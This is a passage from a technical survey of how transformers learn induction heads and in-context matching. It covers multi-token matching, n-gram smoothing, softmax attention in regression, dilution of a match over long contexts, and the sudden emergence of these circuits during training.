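A simulation suggests that the mechanism can emerge even when attention starts out less concentrated than the theorem requires. Chen and colleagues used $M=H=3$, where $H$ is the number of heads, and contexts of $L=100$ tokens, with the two preceding tokens as parents. The detailed description gives an alphabet of $d=3$ symbols, but another passage says $d=2$. The setup violated two of the theorem's conditions, because each head initially gave its corresponding position only about 91% of its attention and most transition probabilities were close to zero or one. The feed-forward layer still quickly selected the two parents, and the attention of the two corresponding heads became more concentrated. The third head barely changed because it wasn't used by the selected set. The trained model also worked on contexts of 10 to 1,000 tokens, and its loss mostly fell as the context grew.

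### Do the three rates justify separate stages?

Chen and colleagues argue that if selection converges exponentially, copying polynomially and the final sharpening logarithmically, then the three should occur in that order when all the weights train together.

However, each rate assumes that the other weights are frozen. The selection and copying stages run at a speed proportional to $a$, which is held close to zero in the theorem. If $a$ could train from the start, it would begin to grow at once, because its own speed would not depend on its tiny starting value. Its growth would become logarithmic only at the end. Which part learns first would then depend on the initial size of the weights, so we can't determine it from the three rates.

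The joint training experiment gives partial support. The model first favoured a wrong set, the tokens two and three back, before the correct set took over and the loss dropped sharply. The correct set's share $p_{S^*}$ levelled off at about 0.6, while two other sets kept about 0.2 each. Joint training therefore found the right parents but did not reduce the match to a single set, so a position that agreed only on one of the other two sets still had about a fifth of the full match score.

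### What transformers can represent

Much more is known about which matches a transformer can represent than about which it can learn. The usual target is the $k$-gram estimate, which is the average of what followed each earlier occurrence of the last $k$ tokens. It suits Markov chains of order $k$, where the next token depends only on the last $k$.

The direct construction uses two attention layers, and each of the $k$ heads in the first layer copies one earlier token. In *Transformers on Markov Data*, Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) show that a three-layer transformer with feed-forward layers and layer normalisation needs only one head per layer. *What One Cannot, Two Can* reduces this to two layers, again with one head each, for any $k$.

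A single head can store several tokens by giving them different shares of attention. For $k=2$, it gives a quarter to the preceding token and three quarters to the one before that. The history "Anna Smith" becomes ¾ Anna + ¼ Smith, and "Smith Anna" becomes ¾ Smith + ¼ Anna, so the mixture identifies the tokens and their order. Layer normalisation scales these mixtures to the same length, so the dot product of two mixtures is largest when they are identical.

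The history of an earlier position excludes the token at that position, but the history used for the prediction must include the query token. Rajaraman and colleagues use an extra layer to produce this second kind of history. In the two-layer construction, the feed-forward network instead derives it from the first kind by removing the oldest token and adding the current one.

This saves heads but requires very sharp attention. Suppose the last $k$ tokens are all the same, and a rival history differs only in its most recent token. To give a true match 99% of the attention split between the two, the head must multiply the similarities by about 90 for $k=2$, 1,300 for $k=3$ and 14,000 for $k=4$. With a separate head for each token, a factor of about 4.6 per matching token is enough for any $k$.

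*How Transformers Get Rich* studies heads whose scores fall steadily with distance. A single such head can't favour the token two back over the preceding one, but several heads combined can approximately isolate the earlier token. With $H$ heads, the error for matching on $n-1$ tokens is at most $(C/H)^q$ for any whole number $q$, where $C$ depends on $n$ and $q$. The construction needs no feed-forward layer if a dot product can measure the similarity of two histories, but adds one for more general similarity functions.

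Trained models learn longer matches. Rajaraman and colleagues found that two-layer transformers with one head per layer learned chains of order 4, and three-layer ones learned order 8, the highest order tested. They also proved that a two-layer attention-only model can't match on four tokens if it has a single first-layer head whose attention depends only on position, so the feed-forward layers and normalisation seem to matter in practice. In *What One Cannot, Two Can*, first-layer attention in a model trained on order-3 chains increased from the preceding token to the one three back and was close to zero beyond that, much as in the construction.

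None of these results proves that training finds the constructions. The convergence proofs in *What One Cannot, Two Can* and *How Transformers Get Rich* cover only one-token matches. Of the works discussed here, only Chen and colleagues prove convergence for longer histories, and their proof uses a specially designed feed-forward layer and heads that already almost copy the right tokens when training begins.

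### Mixing histories of different lengths

Even with the right history length, exact matches may be too rare to rely on. With five symbols there are 25 possible pairs, so in a sequence of 64 tokens each pair occurs only about two or three times. If a pair occurred twice and "A" followed both times, exact counting gives "A" a probability of one, which is overconfident.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show how the same two-layer circuit can soften its counts. The first layer copies the last $k$ tokens with separate heads. The second layer adds $\beta_i$ to a position's score if its history agrees with the current one at distance $i$. A position with matching distances $M$ therefore gets a share of attention proportional to

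$$\exp\Big(\sum_{i\in M}\beta_i\Big).$$

Here partial matches count too. Take $k=2$, five equally common symbols and the same $\beta$ for both distances. In a long context, attention is divided as follows:

| $\beta$ | Both tokens match | One token matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 1 | 16% | 48% | 35% |
| 2 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% | 0.5% |

When $\beta$ is very large, only full matches count and the circuit becomes the $k$-gram estimate. At moderate values, it mixes predictions from long histories, short histories and overall token frequencies. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, used in classical language models, is similar but mixes predictions in fixed proportions, while the transformer's proportions depend on the matches in each sequence. If a sequence has no full match, the partial matches receive about 96% of the attention at $\beta=4$. The circuit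 also uses matches with gaps, such as agreement only on the token two back.

A special token at the start of the sequence can also smooth the counts. If the head always gives this token some attention, and the token represents a uniform distribution over all symbols, the effect is like adding a constant to every count. In the example, adding one to each count lowers the probability of "A" from 1 to 3/7.

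D'Angelo and colleagues trained models on order-2 chains with five symbols. In one version, the transition probabilities for each pair were independent, so what followed one pair gave no information about what followed another. Models trained without a start token still spread attention over partial matches. This made their predictions less extreme, and they came close to the best possible predictor. Models trained with a start token attended to exact matches and the start token, as the theory predicts.

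In the other version, where pairs with the same most recent token had similar transition probabilities, the models used partial matches even when they had a start token. They gave more weight to agreement on the most recent token than on the older one. A version of the circuit with only two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, did as well as the fully trained models. A standard transformer with feed-forward layers and normalisation learned the same attention pattern, which is good evidence that mixing isn't an artefact of the simplified architecture. D'Angelo and colleagues don't prove that training converges to mixing, or which values of $\beta$ are best.

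These results fit the selection of a single set only when partial matches are useless, as in the independent chains with a start token. In the other cases, the trained models use several sets. The architecture of Chen and colleagues could do the same. If $p_S$ is one half for each of the two single-token sets, a full match scores $a$ and a partial match scores $a/2$, as in the mixing circuit with $\beta=a/2$. Their theorem ends with one set because the coefficients are trained while $a$ is close to zero, so the best set at that point takes all the weight before the model has learned to use any of them. The 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 split under joint training looks more like mixing.

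The similarity between histories can also be hidden. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each of 16 tokens stood for a hidden pair of features, with a new assignment in every sequence. Each feature followed its own Markov chain, so tokens that shared a feature provided information about each other. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer models lost 0.134 to 0.143 bits per token compared with a predictor that knew the true probabilities, close to the 0.124 bits lost by a method that estimates each token's transitions separately. Eight-layer models with more training lost 0.040 bits, against 0.038 for the best possible predictor without that knowledge.

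The relevant distance can also change from one sequence to the next, so a set of distances stored in the weights, as in the generalized induction head, can't be right for every sequence. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, studied this case with chains in which each token depends on one earlier token, at a distance the model has to infer from the context. The transition probabilities are the same in every sequence, so the model can store them in its weights. In their three-layer construction, the first layer measures how well each possible distance explains each token, the second averages this evidence over the sequence, and the third copies the token at the distance with the most support. Trained three-layer models performed as well as the construction and had similar attention patterns, while attention-only models with two layers failed at the task.

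## When attention settles on one match and when it stays spread out

In most of the tasks covered so far, the prompt contains an exact copy of either the query token or the tokens before it. With continuous inputs, such as random vectors of real numbers, exact repeats have probability zero. A head can then attend to the closest example or average over many. In linear regression, where each label is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, trained heads average over many examples.

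### Why the closest example is a poor guide in regression

Suppose a prompt contains $N$ examples. Each input $x_j$ is a standard Gaussian vector in $d$ dimensions, and its label is $\beta^\top x_j$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Each prompt has its own random $\beta$, scaled so that the labels have variance one before the noise. For a query $q$, a head with score scale $\omega$ and output weight $\mu$ predicts

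$$\hat y=\mu\sum_j a_j y_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{\omega x_j^\top q}}{\sum_i e^{\omega x_i^\top q}} .$$

In high dimensions, every example is far from the query. With $d=30$ and $N=100$, even the best-aligned example typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.4 with the query. Copying its label gives a mean squared error of about 1.26, which is worse than always predicting zero.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, calculated the best weights for such a head. (The same four researchers wrote *Unveiling Induction Heads*.) When $N$ and $d$ are large, the error is approximately

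$$(1-\mu\omega)^2+(1+\sigma^2)\,\mu^2\,\frac{e^{d\omega^2}}{N}.$$

The first term is the error from getting the overall size of the prediction wrong. The second is random error, which grows as attention becomes more concentrated, because the head then averages over fewer labels. With the best $\mu$, the total is $R/(1+R)$, where

$$R=(1+\sigma^2)\,\frac dN\cdot\frac{e^B}{B},\qquad B=d\omega^2 .$$

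The factor $e^B/B$ is smallest at $B=1$, so the best score scale is $\omega=1/\sqrt d$. Scores then have a standard deviation of about one, and attention is about as spread out as if the head divided it evenly among 37% of the examples.

Chen and colleagues contrast this with the concentrated attention that Huang and colleagues found, and attribute the difference to Huang and colleagues' orthogonal tokens and noiseless labels. Noise seems to matter less than the lack of a close example. In the formula, it only multiplies $R$ by $1+\sigma^2$, and $B=1$ remains the best choice even with no noise at all. For 100 noiseless examples in 30 dimensions, the approximate errors are:

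| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Copy the label of the best-aligned example | 1.26 |
| Always predict zero | 1.00 |
| Copy that label and rescale it optimally | 0.82 |
| One softmax head with $\omega=1/\sqrt d$ | 0.45 |
| Two softmax heads with opposite signs | 0.23 |
| Least-squares regression | 0 |

Chen and colleagues also prove that gradient flow finds the one-head solution. Their model has several heads, and each example has several labels that depend on separate blocks of coordinates. At first, each label's output weight is slightly larger in one head than in the others. That output weight and the head's score scale speed up each other's growth until one head handles the label almost alone. The growth rate of the score scale $\omega$ contains the factor $1-d_i\omega^2$, where $d_i$ is the number of coordinates in the block, so growth stops when $\omega$ reaches $1/\sqrt{d_i}$.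 The match score in Huang and colleagues' lookup task has no such limit.

When there are as many heads as labels, having each head handle one label reduces the error by a factor of about $H$, the number of heads, compared with the best single head. Each head can ignore the coordinates that don't affect its own label, so it works in a space with $H$ times fewer dimensions.

The theorem assumes that the key and query weights start at the same values. Their updates are then the same, so each score scale is always a square and can never become negative, which rules out a better solution.

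### Two heads with opposite signs

The experiments in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* reached the better solution from ordinary random weights, using prompts of 40 examples in five dimensions. A single head ended with a score scale of 0.52 and an output weight of 1.42. With two heads, the score scales were about $+0.13$ and $-0.13$ and the output weights about $+3.5$ and $-3.5$. The positive head gives more weight to examples that point in the same direction as the query and adds their labels, while the negative head gives more weight to examples that point the other way and subtracts theirs. This works because a linear function has opposite values at opposite inputs.

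In the single-head model, the best-aligned of the 40 examples typically gets about 15% of the attention. In the two-head model, that example gets about 4.5% of the positive head's attention, not far above the 2.5% it would get if attention were spread evenly.

Softmax is nearly linear when scores are this small. For a small score $s_j$, $e^{s_j}\approx 1+s_j$. If $\bar s$ is the average score, the attention share becomes

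$$a_j\approx\frac{1+s_j}{N(1+\bar s)}\approx\frac1N\,(1+s_j-\bar s).$$

For two tokens whose scores differ by 0.2, this approximation gives the higher-scoring token a share of 0.550, close to the exact value of 0.5498. For a difference of 4, it gives 1.5, which is impossible for a share, instead of 0.98.

Substituting $s_j=\omega x_j^\top q$ into the head's prediction gives

$$\hat y\approx\mu\bar y+\frac{\mu\omega}{N}\sum_j y_j\,(x_j-\bar x)^\top q ,$$

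where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages of the inputs and labels. The first term is the same for every query, so it adds only error. A single head can't remove it. If $\omega$ is small, $\mu$ must be large to give the prediction the right size, and a large $\mu$ amplifies $\bar y$. In a pair of heads with opposite signs, the two $\bar y$ terms cancel and the useful terms add up:

$$\hat y\approx\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_j y_j\,(x_j-\bar x)^\top q,\qquad \eta=2\mu\omega .$$

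This is the prediction of a linear model after one step of gradient descent from zero, with step size $\eta$ and centred inputs. The trained weights give $\eta=0.887$, and the theoretical optimum is $1/(1+(1+\sigma^2)d/N)$, or 0.879 for the experiment's noise variance of 0.1.

For the pair, the factor $e^B/B$ in the error becomes $\sinh(B)/B$, which falls towards one as $B$ goes to zero. The best score scale is therefore as small as possible, and the error term $R$ is smaller than a single head's by a factor of $e\approx2.7$. The trained scale stayed at 0.13, where $\sinh(B)/B$ is only about 0.1% above its minimum, so shrinking it further would have reduced the error very little. During training, the score scale first rose and then fell.

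Adding more heads didn't change the prediction. In one run with four heads, three formed a positive and a negative group, and the fourth ended close to zero. Replacing the exponential in the softmax with $1+\tanh$ also gave nearly the same predictor, so this task depends little on the softmax's ability to focus on one token.

The experiments support this account better than the proofs do. The analysis of training uses the approximate error formula and assumes a simplified form for the weights. The proof of optimality covers only heads that share the same absolute score scale.

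### Long prompts of Gaussian tokens

When prompts are very long, softmax attention can behave linearly with scores of any fixed size, not just small ones. Boursier and Boyer (2026) study this case in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*.

Suppose the tokens come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Gamma$, and let $u$ be the vector that turns a token $z$ into its score $u^\top z$. In an infinitely long prompt, softmax multiplies the density of the tokens by $e^{u^\top z}$. Completing the square gives

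$$e^{-\frac12 z^\top\Gamma^{-1}z}\,e^{u^\top z}\;\propto\; e^{-\frac12(z-\Gamma u)^\top\Gamma^{-1}(z-\Gamma u)} .$$

The attended tokens thus have the same Gaussian distribution as before, but centred at $\Gamma u$. The head's output is a fixed matrix times $\Gamma u$, and $u$ is a linear function of the query.

The prompt length needed to keep attention spread out depends on the standard deviation $r$ of the scores. According to Chen and colleagues, the sum of the squared attention shares is about $e^{r^2}/N$ for a prompt of $N$ tokens, as long as $r$ is well below $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. So $N$ must be much larger than $e^{r^2}$, which is 2.7 for $r=1$, 55 for $r=2$ and about 8,100 for $r=3$. A head with $r=3$ focuses on a few tokens in a prompt of 100 tokens but behaves almost linearly in a prompt of a million.

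Boursier and Boyer prove that this similarity lasts throughout training. For in-context linear regression, a softmax layer trained on long enough prompts ends with an error arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Unlike Chen and colleagues' theorem, theirs allows correlated input coordinates, but it doesn't specify how long the prompts must be.

In the experiments, linear attention had lower error than softmax attention at every prompt length, and the gap narrowed as prompts grew. The factor of $e$ between a single softmax head and one step of gradient descent would produce such a gap. However, the analysis assumes that the query has no special relation to any one token in the prompt. If a single token holds the answer, a head with fixed weights gives that token a share of attention that shrinks toward zero as the prompt grows.

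### Attention as an averaging window

For functions that aren't linear, nearby examples are more informative than distant ones, and the question is how far the average should reach. Mokhtari (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, a talk on joint work with Liam Collins and three other colleagues, answers it for inputs on a sphere. On a sphere, a larger dot product means a smaller distance, so attention is proportional to

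$$e^{-\frac w2\|x_j-q\|^2}.$$

The score scale $w$ sets the radius of the averaging window, which is about $1/\sqrt w$. A narrow window contains few examples, so label noise has a large effect, while a wide window includes examples whose true values differ from the query's.

In $d$ dimensions, the number of examples in the window is proportional to $N w^{-d/2}$, so the noise contributes an error of order $\sigma^2w^{d/2}/N$. If the function's steepness is at most $L$, values within the window differ by up to about $L/\sqrt w$, which contributes an error of up to order $L^2/w$. Balancing the two gives

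$$w\approx\left(\frac{NL^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{2/(d+2)} .$$

The theorem in the talk covers random piecewise-linear functions with one kink. It puts the best $w$ between the same ratio raised to the power $1/d$ and that ratio raised to the power $2/d$, a range that includes this exponent for $d\ge2$. Attention should therefore narrow when the function is steep and widen when the labels are noisy. It should also narrow as the number of examples grows, but this effect is tiny in high dimensions. Under the balance above, doubling $w$ requires four times as many examples in two dimensions and about 65,000 times as many in 30.

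The theorem describes the weights that minimise the loss and doesn't prove that training finds them, but in experiments the score scale did grow faster when the training functions were steeper. Steepness mattered more than the type of function. Heads trained on linear, piecewise-linear or cosine functions of steepness 1 all worked on the other two types. But heads trained on cosine functions of steepness 0.1 or 10 did badly on cosine functions of steepness 1, because their windows had the wrong width.

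The window can have different widths in different directions. If labels depend on only a few directions in the input space, the best head ignores distances in all the others. Mokhtari gives this result for linear functions with either noiseless labels or only two examples per prompt.

The comparison with regression is affected by these heads having a fixed output weight of one. A wide window shrinks a linear function's average towards zero by a known factor, which a free output weight can correct. For other functions, a single output weight isn't enough. Chen and colleagues calculate that when a head trained on linear functions receives a polynomial, with 100 dimensions and a very long prompt, it returns the linear part at the correct size, the quadratic part at a tenth of its correct size, and the constant part at ten times its correct size.

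### One hidden match among continuous tokens

Continuous inputs can also lead to sharp attention, as in the Gaussian Match-and-Copy task of Gonon and colleagues. The context consists of $T$ independent Gaussian vectors $e_1,\dots,e_T$ of length about one. The task picks a hidden position $t_0$ at random and generates the query as

$$e=\rho\,e_{t_0}+\text{noise},$$

with just enough noise to give the query the same distribution as the other tokens. The target is a fixed linear transformation of the next vector, $e_{t_0+1}$, plus a little noise. The matched token looks like any other, and its successor is unrelated to it, so memorising pairs is useless. Only the correlation with the query reveals the match.

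In one of the main settings, the vectors have 16 dimensions and $\rho=0.69$. The dot product of the query with its match is 0.69 on average, while dot products with unrelated tokens average zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. With eight tokens in the context, the match usually stands out. In regression, by contrast, even the example best aligned with the query is aligned only by chance, and every other example also carries information about the answer.

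Gonon and colleagues trained small transformers with the GPT-2 and Llama 3 designs. In the two-layer models, first-layer heads learned to put close to 100% of their attention on the previous token, and second-layer heads learned to do the same for the token after the match. Models with up to 32 layers developed the same circuit, but one-layer models never solved the task. In tests with up to 1,024 tokens or dimensions, every model that solved the task had both kinds of head.

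Longer contexts require more dimensions. In 16 dimensions, about one unrelated token in 370 has a dot product with the query above 0.69, so a context of 1,024 tokens would usually contain a false match that scores higher than the average true match. In 32 dimensions, only about one unrelated token in 23,000 exceeds 0.69. This fits the finding that training took longer when the context was long relative to the dimension.

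To test whether the circuit works on other data, Gonon and colleagues froze a trained model's internal layers and retrained only its input and output maps on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two characters with random labels, then repeated one of them and asked for its label. The test characters didn't appear in training. The model reached 90% accuracy with a third of the computation that a model trained from scratch needed. It later reached 99%, which the other model didn't do within the same training budget. The circuit isn't tied to Gaussian data, although the matching was easy in this task because the repeated image was an exact copy of one of only two candidates.

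Four designs without attention did much worse than the transformers, despite having similar numbers of weights and using similar amounts of computation per prediction. The comparison used one of the easiest versions of the task, with eight tokens and $\rho=0.83$. The transformers reached the lowest possible error, 0.01, within 2,000 training steps. After 20,000 steps, the state-space model S4 had an error of about 0.05, H3 and Hyena were above 0.1, and a recurrent network was between 0.2 and 0.4.

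H3 and Hyena were designed to do well on recall tasks with discrete tokens, but their success there doesn't carry over to matching by correlation. Limited memory is an unlikely cause, because the whole context contains only 128 numbers and the recurrent network's internal state has 208. The comparison leaves out newer designs such as Mamba.

### Weights that grow towards the widest margin

Gonon and colleagues also analyse a reduced model in which the query is an exact copy of the match and the target is exactly the next token. The first layer is a fixed previous-token head, the value matrix is fixed, and gradient descent trains only the merged query-key matrix $W$ on a finite set of prompts. For each wrong position $t$, the margin is the difference between its score and the match score:

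$$m_t=(e_{t_0}-e_t)^\top W e .$$

The max-margin solution $\hat W$ is the smallest matrix for which every margin in the training set is at least one. Multiplying it by a large number makes all the margins large, so attention becomes almost completely concentrated.

Theorem 4.1 states that if training drives the loss to zero, and some further conditions hold, the direction of $W$ approaches that of $\hat W$. Its size after $\tau$ steps grows as

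$$\|W(\tau)\|\approx\tfrac12\,\|\hat W\|\ln\tau .$$

The smallest margins therefore grow as $\frac12\ln\tau$, and the attention on wrong tokens shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt\tau$. As in Huang and colleagues' lookup task, the factor of $\frac12$ arises because the gradient of the squared error shrinks as the square of the attention on wrong tokens.

Geometry prevents the weights from settling at a finite size. With finite scores, every token gets some attention, so the output is a mixture of all the candidates. That mixture can equal the target exactly only if some mixture of the other tokens also does. In two dimensions, for instance, the target could lie halfway between two wrong tokens, and spread-out attention could give a perfect answer. Gonon and colleagues prove that for random data, with high probability, no mixture of the wrong tokens equals the target if the dimension is large enough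 relative to the number of wrong tokens.

The theorem assumes that the loss vanishes, so it doesn't show that training succeeds. It also assumes that the squared gradients have a finite sum over training and that certain interactions between tokens fade late in training. Gonon and colleagues checked these conditions on one representative run. In other runs, the cosine similarity between $W$ and $\hat W$ generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95, and they couldn't tell whether the similarity was still rising or training had settled on another direction.

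Earlier max-margin results, as Gonon and colleagues describe them, concern losses that always fall as margins grow. In 2018, Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on logistic regression approaches the max-margin direction if some boundary separates the classes perfectly. In 2023, Tarzanagh and colleagues extended this idea to token selection by a single attention layer, and showed that training can also end at a direction that is best only among its neighbours. For a cross-entropy loss on the position of the match, the weights grow as $\|\hat W\|\ln\tau$, twice as fast as under the squared error. The squared error is harder to analyse because some data allow a perfect fit with finite weights, and because its gradient doesn't have to increase every margin.

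Unlimited growth also depends on the exact match. In the full task, with a noisy query, the best prediction weights each candidate's successor by the probability that the candidate is the true match. Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a softmax of dot products multiplied by

$$\frac{d\rho}{1-\rho^2},$$

apart from a correction for the lengths of the vectors. For 16 dimensions and $\rho=0.69$, the multiplier is about 21. It tends to infinity only as $\rho$ approaches one, so a model that learns the noisy task perfectly should stop sharpening at some point.

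### How context length dilutes a match

A match score that is high enough for a short context can be far too low for a long one. If one of $N$ tokens matches and the others all have a score of zero, the match score must exceed $\ln(9(N-1))$ for the match to get more than 90% of the attention.

| Tokens in the context | Match score for a 90% share | Share with a match score of 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.8 | 90% |
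| 1,000 | 9.1 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 11.4 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 13.7 | 0.9% |

The required score rises by only 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length, but a trained head doesn't automatically produce higher scores on longer prompts. If its scores can't differ by more than some amount $S$, no token's share of attention can exceed $e^S/(e^S+N-1)$, which goes to zero as the context grows. Further training on short prompts would increase the margin slowly. At the rate in Theorem 4.1, raising it from 6.8 to 11.4 takes about 10,000 times as many steps. Training on long prompts should work much better, because the error is large when the match gets little attention, and this produces a large gradient.

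Variation among the wrong tokens' scores raises the score the match must reach. If these scores have a standard deviation of $r$, and the context is long enough for the averages to be reliable, the increase is $r^2/2$. For $r=2$, the required score with 10,000 tokens rises from 11.4 to 13.4. Multiplying all scores by a constant raises the match score but also increases $r$, so it helps only if the match stands out clearly enough.

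Dilution is a problem mainly when the number of matches stays fixed while the context grows, as with a name that appears once near the start of a long document. In Huang and colleagues' task, the number of matches grows with the prompt, so length hardly matters. In the theorem in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, the match score instead grows with the logarithm of the context length.

Longer prompts help heads that average over examples. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* trained softmax attention models on prompts of 40 examples, and their error kept falling as test prompts grew to 100 examples. A linear attention model trained the same way got worse beyond 40 because its weights had learned a scaling factor for that length. Softmax instead divides by a total computed over the current prompt, so it adjusts to the length.

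## Why matching appears suddenly during training

When small transformers learn a successor match, the loss often stays almost flat for a long time and then drops steeply. In the models that Gonon and colleagues trained, the attention patterns of previous-token heads and induction heads stayed close to random while the loss was flat, and both kinds of head appeared during the drop. Language models show a similar sudden change. The usual explanation is that the parts of the circuit do little on their own, because one head copies the preceding token and a later head has to use that copy to find the match.

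### Two weights that need each other

Suppose a model's output is the product $xy$ of two weights, and the correct output is 1. With the loss $\frac12(1-xy)^2$, gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=y\,(1-xy),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x\,(1-xy).$$

While the product is small, each weight grows at a rate equal to the other. Under that simple rule, two weights that start at 0.01 take 2.3 time units to reach 0.1 and another 2.3 to reach 1. Their product goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 and then to 1, so almost all of the improvement comes in the second half, even though the weights grow by the same percentage in every time unit. The full equations slow the growth near the end, when little error is left:

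| Time | Each weight | Product | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6.9 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

Starting the weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau by 2.3 time units and doesn't change the shape of the drop. If both weights start at exactly zero, they never change. That point is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. If $y$ is instead fixed at 1, $x$ starts to grow immediately and there is no plateau.

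The effect is stronger with three weights, because each grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. Weights that all start at 0.01 take 90 time units to reach 0.1 but only 9 more to reach 1.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) looked for such interacting parts in a real two-layer transformer. Each prompt contained two images of handwritten characters with random labels, followed by one of the characters again. The model first learned to pick one of the two labels in the prompt, which is right half the time. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while before reaching 99.99%.

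Singh and colleagues then held some parts of the circuit at their ideal behaviour from the start of training, so the model had to learn only the rest. For a model with a single second-layer head, a perfect first layer shortened the sudden change from about 200,000 training steps to 75,000. When the model had to learn only how to copy the chosen label to the output, the loss fell smoothly, with no plateau. The loss curve was also fairly smooth when the model had to learn only the match. They conclude that the delay comes from the interaction of three parts: passing on the preceding token, matching it with the query, and copying the label to the output. More character classes slowed the match but not the copying, while more labels slowed the copying but not the match.

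### From thousands of weights to three

A real circuit has far more than three weights, so treating it as a product of a few numbers needs justification. Muşat and colleagues justify this for a small task. A prompt lists $N$ pairs of an item and its label, then repeats one item, and the model has to give that item's label. All the vectors are new and random in every prompt, so the model can't memorise any pair. The position vector of each label is a fixed transformation $M$ of its item's position vector, which lets the model learn to link the two.

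The model has two attention layers with one head each and a linear output layer. It has no feedforward layers or value matrices, and it is disentangled, like the transformer of Nichani and colleagues.

The proof that training stays in 19 dimensions relies on symmetry. Rotating all the item and label vectors in the same way doesn't change the distribution of the random data, so it can't change the average gradient. But a rotation $F$ turns a block $G$ of the gradient into $FGF^\top$, so $G$ must equal $FGF^\top$. Only multiples of the identity satisfy this for every rotation, so a block of $D\times D$ weights has just one number that can vary. Blocks that compare positions have two, one for the identity and one for $M$, and many blocks stay at zero. Since the weights start at zero, they keep this form throughout training. This leaves 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in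 the output. For $D=100$, these 19 numbers replace 280,000 weights.

The three numbers that grew large in the experiments are the ones an induction head needs:

- $\alpha$, in the first layer, makes each label attend to the item just before it.
- $\beta$, in the second layer, makes the query attend to the label that holds a copy of the same item.
- $\gamma$, in the output layer, passes on the label that the second layer found.

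Muşat and colleagues then prove that, in a model where only these three numbers can change, $\gamma$ always emerges first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. The proof assumes orthonormal vectors, gradient flow and a start at zero, and a number counts as having emerged once it passes one half. The time $\gamma$ takes to emerge is proportional to $N$, while the times for $\beta$ and $\alpha$ are proportional to $N^2$, so these two take roughly 100 times as long with 100 pairs as with ten.

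$\gamma$ can grow straight away for the same reason as the output matrix of Bietti and colleagues, because an untrained head returns an average that includes the correct label, here with a weight of about $1/(2N)$. This helps only a little. For ten pairs, the best value of $\gamma$ lowers the squared error from 1 to about 0.96.

Once $\gamma$ has grown, attending to the right label improves the second layer's prediction. The untrained first layer gives each position an average of the tokens so far, so the right label already holds a faint copy of its item. The copy's weight and the label's share of attention are both of order $1/N$, so the gradient for $\beta$ is of order $1/N^2$, which is why matching takes so long to appear. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have both grown, a sharper copy immediately improves the prediction, so $\alpha$ grows quickly.

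This plateau differs from the one in the two-weight example. The weights start at exactly zero and still leave the plateau, because softmax gives every token some attention from the start. The plateau's length depends on how thinly softmax spreads attention across the prompt, not on how small the starting weights are.

The theorem also assumes that the query always repeats the last item in the list. Before training, the correct label's position is then the only label position that can contain a copy of that item, which makes $\beta$ easier to learn. In the experiments on the full set of weights, the query repeated a random item, and the same three numbers emerged.

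A follow-up paper, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), extends the symmetry argument to deeper models with several heads, and to tasks such as matching on several tokens. A three-layer model with one head per layer can build its induction head from any two of the layers. The starting weights determined which pair formed it, but not in a simple way. For instance, the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a large starting weight that it didn't use. The proof covers weights that start inside the low-dimensional space, and experiments showed that weights starting elsewhere move towards it.

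### Plateaus at simpler solutions

A model on a plateau may already have learned something useful. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on in-context Markov chains, mostly with two or three symbols and sequences of 100 tokens. At first the models gave every symbol the same probability. They soon changed to the unigram solution, which predicts each symbol according to how often it has occurred in the sequence. After a long plateau they switched rapidly to the bigram solution, which requires an induction head to count what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

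For two symbols with uniformly random transition probabilities and long sequences, the average losses of the three strategies are about 0.69, 0.56 and 0.48. The unigram solution, which uses no matching, therefore gives about 60% of the possible improvement. All ten runs with different random seeds went through the same phases, though at different times. One-layer models stayed at the unigram solution even after eight times as much training. When each symbol depended on the two before it, models with three heads per layer and 200-token sequences went through four stages, ending with the trigram solution, which matches on both symbols.

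Edelman and colleagues explain the order with a simplified model that has no softmax. A table of scores between symbols stands in for the second layer, and a set of weights, one for each distance back in the sequence, stands in for the first. Within each part, all values start equal. For two symbols, the first gradient step raises the scores between equal symbols about four times as much as the others, so an equality test begins to form. The same step raises the first layer's weight on the current token most, and its weights on more distant tokens less and less, so it does not single out the preceding token. A first layer that attends to the current token, combined with a nearly even score table, is the unigram solution.

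The weight on the preceding token grows fastest only at the second step, when the equality test is partly formed. The weights on tokens three back, five back and so on also grow, although they are useless in the final solution. The two-state example for Nichani and colleagues' first layer had the same pattern, with a positive signal at odd distances and none at even ones. Edelman and colleagues also saw this pattern in a transformer with two symbols, after about 64,000 training sequences.

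They suspect that the unigram solution delays the bigram one. Transformers trained on chains where both symbols are about equally common, which makes symbol frequencies nearly useless for prediction, learned faster and had no long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. But in this family of chains, making the frequencies less informative also makes each symbol depend more strongly on the one before it, and some of the speed-up may come from that stronger dependence.

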